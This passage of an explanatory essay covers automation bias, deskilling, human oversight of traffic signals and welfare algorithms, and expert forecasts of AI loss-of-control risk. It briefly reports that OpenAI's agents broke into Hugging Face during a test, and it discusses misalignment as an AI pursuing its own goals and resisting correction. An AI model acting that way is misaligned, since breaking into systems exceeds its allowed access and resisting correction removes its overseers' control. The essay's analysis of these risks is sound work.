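| Inexperienced (11) | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group of radiologists was wrong more often than right after bad advice. The figures compare readings after good advice with readings after bad advice, so they do not show how many of these mammograms the radiologists would have misread without advice.

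Teaching people to check AI's answers may not be enough to stop them from being misled by its errors. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI, including how to check its answers. Doctors who saw correct advice from a language model scored about 85 per cent on their diagnoses, compared with about 73 per cent for those who saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The trial was small and used written cases, but the doctors were free to ignore the advice.

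A traffic operator has some advantages over these doctors. She can watch a queue grow on a camera, and drivers will call to complain. She is most likely to miss errors that nobody reports, such as a long wait for a few pedestrians.

### Losing the skill

Someone who spots the error still has to know what to do instead. In a 2025 paper in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. They compared examinations done without the AI in the three months before the clinics introduced it and the three months after. Doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of these examinations before the introduction and 22.4 per cent after it.

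A fall of 6 percentage points would matter a good deal to patients. But the researchers did not assign patients to the two periods at random, so the patients or the doctors' workload may have differed between them. The 19 doctors were also very experienced, so the study cannot show whether beginners would lose more skill or never acquire it.

Some skills fade faster than others. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and switched off parts of the automation. The pilots could still handle the aircraft reasonably well by hand, even though they rarely did so. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were, working out the next step and recognising a failed instrument. A signal engineer's comparable loss would be her sense of how traffic moves through her part of the city, more than the arithmetic of a timing plan. Beijing's traffic officers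 would face the same risk if the Chaoyang agents retimed the junctions every day and the officers never practised.

### Does a human check help?

Findings like these led the legal and policy scholar Ben Green to argue that many oversight rules do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he reviewed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and concluded that people mostly cannot do what the policies expect. The rules make it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems, because officials can point to the person overseeing them. If something goes wrong, that person takes the blame for other people's decision to buy the system.

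Green would require agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, and to produce evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public or its representatives approve the system. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act calls for designers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but Qazi's trial suggests that awareness may not protect them much.

Robodebt does not fit part of this argument well, because the staff checks it abolished had prevented a great many false debts. But those staff investigated cases using independent evidence, such as an employer's records, whereas the people Green worries about mostly see a machine's answer and a button to approve it.

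Other research raises the opposite worry, that people make reliable machines perform worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024). On average, people and AI together did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent, the AI 73 per cent, and the two together 90 per cent.

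Across the experiments, combining people and AI tended to help when people were better at the task than the AI alone, and to hurt when the AI was better. A person who is worse at a task than the machine is probably also bad at telling when to overrule it.

Emergency overrides still make sense, because an operator who orders a different plan after a crash knows something the software may not, such as which roads the ambulances will use. But an operator who keeps adjusting the green times of a well-tuned adaptive system because they look wrong probably makes traffic worse. Staff should therefore be able to change the signals whenever they have information the system lacks, and spend less time approving what it does with information it already has.

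### A strike in Los Angeles

All this assumes that the people with access to the controls want the same thing as the city they work for. In August 2006, the union representing Los Angeles traffic engineers was about to strike. The city, worried about sabotage, temporarily blocked the engineers' access to the computer that ran its signals. The *Los Angeles Times* reported that two of them got in anyway and disrupted the lights at four busy junctions. Nobody reported a crash, but the city needed four days to restore the system. Both men later pleaded guilty to illegally accessing a city computer and received probation.

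The machines did not block human control in this case, but centralizing that control had given a few employees power over thousands of lights. A constable on strike in 1910 could have left only his own junction unattended.

By locking out the engineers as a precaution, the city's managers also lost the people best able to correct a fault. Anyone able to rescue the system can also misuse it, so a road agency cannot remove this conflict entirely. It can reduce it by recording every change, requiring two people for the most disruptive ones and saving a plan that a technician can restore at the junction.

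### Taking the lights away

Cities have removed signals permanently, sometimes with good results. In a 1997 study, Bhagwant Persaud and colleagues examined 199 junctions in Philadelphia where the city had replaced signals it no longer considered necessary with stop signs on every approach. Most were on quiet one-way streets. The researchers found about 24 per cent fewer crashes than they would have expected with the signals in place.

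If a city picks junctions that have just had a bad year, crashes will probably fall the next year whatever it does, because bad luck rarely repeats itself. Persaud's team corrected for this by estimating the expected number of crashes from each junction's own record and the record of similar junctions. They estimated an 18 per cent fall in pedestrian crashes, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out an increase. The study also provides little evidence about wide or busy roads, where drivers would find it much harder to take turns.

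The best-known removal of traffic signals is in Drachten, a Dutch town where the engineer Hans Monderman replaced the signals at a junction used by about 22,000 vehicles a day. According to widely quoted figures, the junction had 36 crashes in the four years before the change and 2 in the two years after, a fall from nine a year to one. That drop is too large to be luck alone. But Monderman also rebuilt the junction as a roundabout in an open square, and roundabouts slow drivers down, so these figures can't show what would have happened if he had only switched off the lights.

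In September 2009 the council in Portishead, in south-west England, simply switched off the traffic lights at a busy junction for a four-week trial, and then left them off. Martin Cassini, who had campaigned for the trial, and Richard Wellings reported in *Seeing Red* (2016) that journey times had fallen by more than half without any loss of safety. The shorter journey times are plausible, since signals often hold traffic at an empty junction, but four weeks is too short to show that the junction stayed as safe. If a junction normally has three injury crashes a year, the chance of none in any four weeks is 79 per cent. If removing the lights doubled the crash rate, the chance of none would still be 63 per cent.

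Some American agencies have kept their signals but given up adaptive control. Aleksandar Stevanovic's 2010 Transportation Research Board survey of adaptive systems describes burdens such as detectors that need constant upkeep and software that takes expertise to run. Going back is fairly easy, because the controllers can usually still run a plan based on the time of day. But that plan may be badly out of date. Drivers never experience it while the adaptive system is working, so they don't complain about it and agencies have little reason to keep it current.

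### People who need the signal

Average delays and crash totals can hide a loss for people who relied on the lights. When drivers and pedestrians decide who goes first by looking at one another, a blind person cannot take part. She can use a signal with a sound or a vibrating button to know when traffic has to stop.

Daniel Ashmead and colleagues tested this at a busy two-lane roundabout in Nashville in 2005, with six blind and six sighted people. When traffic was heavy, the blind participants waited about three times as long to cross. The researchers judged the danger serious enough to step in on about 6 per cent of the blind participants' attempts, and never had to for a sighted participant. Twelve people are a small sample, but one dangerous attempt in 17 would soon be intolerable for someone who crosses twice a day.

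A street could also record fewer injuries partly because some of its most vulnerable users find it frightening and avoid it. In 2015 Chris Holmes, a blind member of the House of Lords, surveyed people about British streets where designers had removed kerbs, crossings and other divisions between drivers and pedestrians. In his report *Accidents by Design*, 63 per cent of respondents rated their experience as poor and 35 per cent said they avoided such places. People with strong feelings were probably more likely to answer, so the percentages may not hold for everyone.

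Signals often work badly for older people too. Laura Asher and colleagues (2012) found that 84 per cent of men and 94 per cent of women aged 65 or over in an English health survey walked more slowly than 1.2 metres a second, the speed that British crossings assumed. On a road 12 metres wide, that speed gives people 10 seconds to cross, but a woman walking at 0.8 metres a second needs 15. A longer crossing time would help her more than removing the signal, because without it she would depend on drivers to wait.

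The American federal manual on traffic signals has a cautious removal procedure that gives such problems time to emerge. It advises agencies to cover the lights or set them flashing for at least 90 days, with stop signs in place, and to collect data before deciding. Even after taking down the lights, an agency can leave the poles and cables for a while in case it decides to put the lights back.

### What made it possible to go back

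Philadelphia, Portishead and the agencies that dropped adaptive control all took back decisions they had handed to machines. Each still had a cheap alternative for deciding who went first, either drivers who knew how to take turns or a timetable stored in the controller. A single public body could also make the change without asking a competitor to do the same. Nobody has brought back police officers at every corner, because they are expensive and now do other work.

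Driverless taxis currently meet the same conditions. On 11 November 2026, California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from all freeways after they repeatedly drove into construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The ban lasts until the company shows that it has fixed the problem. The regulator could withdraw permission by order, and most Californians could carry on as before because they or somebody else could still drive.

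Taking over again may become harder. When some San Franciscans wanted robotaxis kept off the streets during big events, Smith told ABC7 that this could only be a short-term answer, because a cleaner still has to get home in the middle of the night and a hospital technician still has to get to work. His examples illustrate, on a small scale, the fifth step in the argument about gradual loss of control, in which people depend on a system too much to switch it off. For now the cleaner can call a taxi with a driver, but if the drivers find other jobs and the next generation never learns to drive, the same DMV order would leave her stranded.

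## How soon might each risk arrive?

If robotaxis slowly replace human drivers, a city could become unable to manage without them long before it tries to, so it is hard to say when this risk would arrive.

Writers on AI often sort such risks into near-term and long-term. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that these labels mix up four separate questions: how advanced the AI has to be, when the effects would be felt, how certain they are, and how extreme they could be. The answers are quite different for Robodebt, bad signal timing and the two kinds of loss of control.

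| | AI required | When the effects come | Certainty | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | None | From 2015 | Well documented | Hundreds of thousands of people |
| Bad signal timing | None, or today's AI | Now | Measurable | Small for most people |
| Gradual loss of control | Today's AI at first, far better AI later | Over years or decades | Disputed | Possibly everyone |
| Sudden loss of control | Far better AI than today's | Perhaps soon after such AI exists | Disputed | Possibly everyone |

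Even a single writer can define "near-term" and "long-term" by different criteria. Prunkl and Whittlestone give the example of a 2017 careers guide by the policy researcher Miles Brundage, which defines near-term issues as those society is dealing with today, and long-term issues as those that arise only, or much more, when AI is far more advanced. Gradual loss of control could fit both definitions, because it might begin with today's software and get much worse as software improves.

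The labels also lead people to argue about dates when they disagree about something else. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which few experts expected superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom had never claimed it was close. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two sides actually disagreed about how important the problem was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. They similarly read Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars as doubt that early work would be productive.

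*Automated Traffic Signals and Human Control* focuses on the lasting effects of fairly ordinary AI, which the labels "near-term" and "long-term" both tend to hide. A city that widens its roads because AI-timed signals attracted more drivers will still have those roads long after it replaces the software.

### Three dates for one risk

It helps to ask separately when a process starts, when its harm becomes visible and when people can no longer undo it. The first two can be years apart. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* points out that in the 2010 flash crash, share prices collapsed within minutes, whereas the move to automated trading had taken years. The crash did not become irreversible, because most prices recovered the same afternoon.

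Gradual loss of control could start soon but become irreversible only much later. People would have a long time to correct it, but only if they noticed. Suppose a city stops training signal engineers in 2027 because AI does their work. The last experienced engineer retires in 2045, and in 2050 the city discovers that the AI has been timing its junctions badly for years. By then it has nobody who can take over. Acting would have been easiest in 2027, before anything had gone wrong. The city could still recover by hiring engineers from elsewhere, unless other cities had stopped training them too.

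In a sudden loss of control, visible harm might come at almost the same time as the point of no return. The same paper compares this to the military coup in Chile on 11 September 1973, which ended 46 years of democratic rule. Six months earlier, President Salvador Allende's coalition had increased its share of the vote, so election results would have given an observer little warning. The comparison is imperfect because soldiers carried out the coup and their dictatorship ended after 17 years. But it shows why a calm period is weak evidence of safety when whoever poses the danger has a reason to hide it.

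### What 272 experts expected by 2030

The largest recent attempt to compare AI risks over a fixed period is a Delphi study, in which experts answer a survey anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and then revise their own. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2026, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 risks. They ran three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 people completed them.

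Experts judged severity only for risks they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this for two scenarios: "business as usual", in which organisations and governments take no further measures against AI risks, and "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

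Examples of catastrophic harm included more than a million deaths, more than US$100 billion in losses, and the worldwide collapse of democracy. Any one of these was enough, because MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, told experts to judge by the most severe kind of harm they expected. Examples of negligible harm included a brief outage of traffic control.

Three of the 24 risks directly concern loss of control. "Overreliance" covers trusting or depending on AI too much, emotionally or in practical matters. "Loss of human agency" covers people handing over important decisions to AI, or AI making decisions that reduce human control, so it comes closest to gradual loss of control. Misalignment, which the study describes as AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human ones, comes closest to sudden loss. The table gives the average probability of catastrophic harm by 2030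 for these three risks and four of the risks experts rated most severe.

| Risk | Business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | About 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| Overreliance | Above 5% | Between 5% and 10% |
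| Loss of human agency | Above 5% | Between 5% and 10% |

With mitigations, all 24 risks stayed above 5 per cent, and only five stayed above 10 per cent. Overreliance and loss of agency were not among those five, so both fall between 5 and 10 per cent. The figures therefore do not show whether experts thought misalignment or loss of agency was more likely to cause a catastrophe once governments and companies had taken precautions.

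### How much the percentages mean

These probabilities are surprisingly high, partly because the threshold for a catastrophe is lower than the word suggests. One expert pointed out that if a million software engineers earning $100,000 each were out of work for a year, the loss would reach $100 billion. That would count as a catastrophe even if society as a whole was doing well and nobody had lost control of anything.

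Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) summed up the results as a 20 per cent chance that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do harm on a scale that could kill millions of people. Deaths on that scale are only one of the outcomes the experts counted. Axios published the article a week after news broke of the attack on Hugging Face, but the experts had finished answering eight months earlier, so the attack could not have influenced their answers.

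Forecasting tournaments with a much stricter definition of catastrophe have produced much lower figures. Participants put the probability of a catastrophe causing around 800 million deaths by 2030 at between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent. Saeri and colleagues consider their own results broadly consistent with those of forecasting platforms, to within a factor of ten, though a factor of ten allows for considerable disagreement.

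The experts specialised in AI risk but did not have a record of accurate forecasts, and specialists often give extreme events higher probabilities than good forecasters do. People who agree to take a survey about AI risk may also be more worried than their colleagues. Of the experts whose region was known, 79 per cent came from Europe or North America. The experts disagreed sharply about misalignment. Some thought present-day AI could not form goals of its own, while others doubted that anyone knew how to prevent this.

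Adding the probabilities together would be a mistake because many of the risks overlap. A cyberattack by a misaligned AI, for example, could count under several headings. Under business as usual, 18 of the risks each had at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, which would add up to at least 180 per cent. Saeri and colleagues did not estimate the chance that at least one catastrophe would happen.

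MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, says that most established approaches to risk would treat a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in five years as intolerable. This is a good reason to act even if the true chance is several times smaller, but it is less useful for deciding what to do first, because the experts did not assess how much any measure would cost or achieve.

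### Why overreliance ranked both 8th and 20th

Experts also named the three risks that worried them most, this time choosing from all 24. Overreliance came 8th, compared with 20th in the ranking by average severity.

Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have chosen risks they had heard a lot about, or cared about harms that the severity scale did not capture. The scale is probably part of the explanation, because it covers ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial losses and violations of privacy, but not losing a skill or becoming dependent on a machine. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may find it easier to imagine a catastrophe from a weapon than from a slow change in society.

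The survey also covered only five years, so experts had to estimate the harm that would occur by 2030 and leave out later harm that would be unavoidable by then. In the example of the city that stops training engineers in 2027, such a survey would record almost no damage.

Several experts' comments explain how someone could reasonably rate a risk as mild by 2030 and still want to work on it first. One said that overreliance develops silently and is very hard to reverse once institutions have adapted to it. Another chose loss of human agency as a top concern because "all the leverage for avoiding the worst case scenarios" might fall within the next five years. The same person expected society to depend so heavily on millions of AI agents that it could not simply turn them off. These are opinions, offered with little evidence.

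### Forecasts of highly capable AI

Sudden loss of control depends on AI that is much more capable than today's, so people often try to estimate when it might happen by asking when such AI will exist. The answers vary by decades, partly because forecasters are predicting different things.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict the future, published one of the later forecasts in June 2026. Its demanding definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI) requires the AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every occupation that is mainly non-physical. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming this happens, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records.

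That condition, which is easy to overlook, lowers the overall chance. If there is an 80 per cent chance of AGI this century, and half of that chance falls before 2050, the overall chance by 2050 is only about 40 per cent. However, the institute has also said that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Forecasters on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, give much earlier dates. In late July 2026 they expected "weakly general AI" in August 2028 and the "first general AI system" in October 2032. The first requires a single system to pass several tests, including a short conversation in which it must seem human, a school exam and an old video game. The second also requires the system to direct a robot to assemble a complicated model car. Neither requires a system to outperform the best professionals at every desk job, which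 helps explain why both dates are well before 2050.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, closely follows the length of tasks AI can complete. METR measures this length by how long each task takes a skilled person. In April 2026, Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and a colleague named Halstead estimated that it was doubling every 4 to 4.5 months.

A trend like this can quickly make a forecast look out of date. In the Delphi study, one expert thought that by 2030 AI might complete engineering tasks that take people 40 to 80 hours. In May 2026 METR estimated that an early version of an Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, could complete tasks that take people at least 16 hours about half the time. Getting from 16 hours to 80 takes 2.3 doublings, which would take nine or ten months at the AI Futures rate. At METR's earlier estimate of the long-run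 trend, one doubling every seven months, it would take about 16 months. But METR warns that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and a system that fails half the time can't be depended on for engineering work.

The International AI Safety Report, written by a large group of experts chaired by Yoshua Bengio, gives no single date. According to its February 2026 edition, progress could plausibly slow, continue at its present rate or speed up dramatically before 2030. The report concluded that AI systems did not yet have the abilities needed for a serious loss of control, but were improving in relevant areas such as working independently.

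### From a capability to a loss of control

These forecasts do not predict disaster. Even if AI that can do nearly all desk work appears in 2032, people would suddenly lose control only if one of these systems also pursued the wrong goal, had a reason to resist correction, and succeeded. That might never happen, or it could happen within months of the AI's appearance. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so it could even happen before the developer releases the system.

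Gradual loss of control would probably take longer, because companies and governments would first have to reorganise around the new systems. If that took ten years, people's work might start to become unnecessary around 2042. If it took 40 years, as long as factories needed to benefit fully from electricity, the date would be around 2072. The same invention could therefore bring one danger almost immediately and the other as much as 40 years later.

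Some harms could occur without any advance in AI capability. Robodebt needed only simple arithmetic, and people can rely too heavily on a mediocre system. One Delphi expert thought AI that is nearly always accurate might be especially risky, because users gradually stop being suspicious of it and then miss its large errors. On this view, some dangers of dependence could arrive before AGI and become less serious if AI grows more reliable.

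A forecast of when AI will reach a certain capability still gives people who fear a sudden loss of control a rough estimate of when the danger could begin. The forecast is much less useful to a welfare agency or a road authority, which can already do harm with its current software.

### A small risk now or a larger one later

The choice between working on present and future risks depends partly on how likely each risk is and when it could happen. In an invented example, two risks would be equally bad, but the present risk has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, starting today, while the future risk has no chance of happening for ten years, then a 5 per cent chance each year.

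The chance that the present risk has happened within *t* years is:

P = 1 − 0.99^t

If the future risk starts after *s* years, the chance that it has happened by a later year *t* is:

F = 1 − 0.95^(t − s)

The table shows both, along with what happens if the future risk starts in three years instead of ten.

| Years from now | Present risk | Future risk, starting in 10 years | Future risk, starting in 3 years |
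|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0% | 9.8% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0% | 30.2% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 40.1% | 58.2% |

If the future risk begins in ten years, it overtakes the present one about 12.4 years from now, compared with about 3.7 years if it begins in three. In general, the two risks are equal after about 1.24 times the wait, so the future risk catches up soon after it begins.

Among people who expect the future risk to be ten years away, those who look five years ahead will put the present risk first, while those who look 20 years ahead will put the future risk first. They can agree on every estimate and still disagree about priorities. In a survey with a five-year window, like the Delphi study, the present risk would be rated at about 5 per cent and the future risk at zero.

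A forecaster who changes her mind about the starting date can reverse the order of the risks without learning anything about how dangerous the technology is. This is why, as Prunkl and Whittlestone observed, beliefs about the speed of progress so strongly influence what people consider urgent. The gap between the forecasts from Metaculus and the Forecasting Research Institute therefore matters for policy, even though much of it comes from their different definitions.

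The example ignores the difference in severity between Robodebt and human extinction, and someone who gives priority to the worst-off people alive today may reject a simple comparison of probabilities. It also assumes a constant yearly chance, which suits a sudden accident better than a gradual process in which each year's decisions make the next year's harder to reverse.

### How long preparation takes

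A distant risk can still be urgent if the protection against it takes a long time to build. Laws, for example, are often slow to take full effect. Public authorities in the EU have about six years from the AI Act's adoption to make most of their older high-risk systems comply, even though these rules are for fairly ordinary software.

Suppose that protection against the future risk also takes six years to put in place and then works perfectly. If the risk starts in ten years, governments can wait four years before beginning and still have the protection ready in time. If it starts in three, they will spend three years unprotected even if they begin today, with a 14 per cent chance of disaster in that time.

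Now suppose each date is equally likely. Starting work today leaves an overall risk of about 7 per cent before the protection is ready. Waiting four years raises it to about 15 per cent, because people are exposed for seven years instead of three if the early date is right. All of this risk comes from the early date, so six years of work may finish too late even though the danger begins, on average, six and a half years from now. Uncertainty about dates is therefore a reason to start long preparations sooner.

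The present risk needs attention because every year of delay adds nearly another percentage point. Some protections are also quick to put in place. A government could within weeks stop issuing debts based only on averaged income, and a road agency could replace its default passwords faster than most laboratories could train a new model.

### Slowing down to gain time

Slowing AI development could allow more time to prepare. The open letter of March 2023 asked for a six-month pause. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company, made a similar call in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued that AI was beginning to help improve itself across the industry. He proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development between companies, and seeking cooperation between countries.

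Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that the industry needed to control its pace and promised to match Anthropic's commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns. On 29 September six companies, including these three, signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls and outside auditors. The accord has no legal force, and Trump promised the same day never to "stifle" AI.

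Evaluators and auditors may find problems earlier, but they slow development only if someone stops work because of what they find. The harder part of Amodei's proposal is coordination. A company that slows down alone gives up customers and influence, and if its rivals continue at full speed, dangerous AI may arrive almost as soon as it would have otherwise.

In the example, a slowdown that moved the start of the future risk from three years away to four would lower the chance of disaster within ten years from about 30 per cent to 26. It would help more if governments used the extra year to prepare. If they began six years of preparation today, the slowdown would reduce their time unprotected from three years to two, and the chance of disaster before they were ready from 14 per cent to 10.

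The same slowdown would do nothing about the present risk and might do little about gradual dependence, because cities and companies could keep handing decisions to the AI they already have. A council worried about dependence would gain more by keeping its engineers in practice than by waiting for AI labs to slow down.
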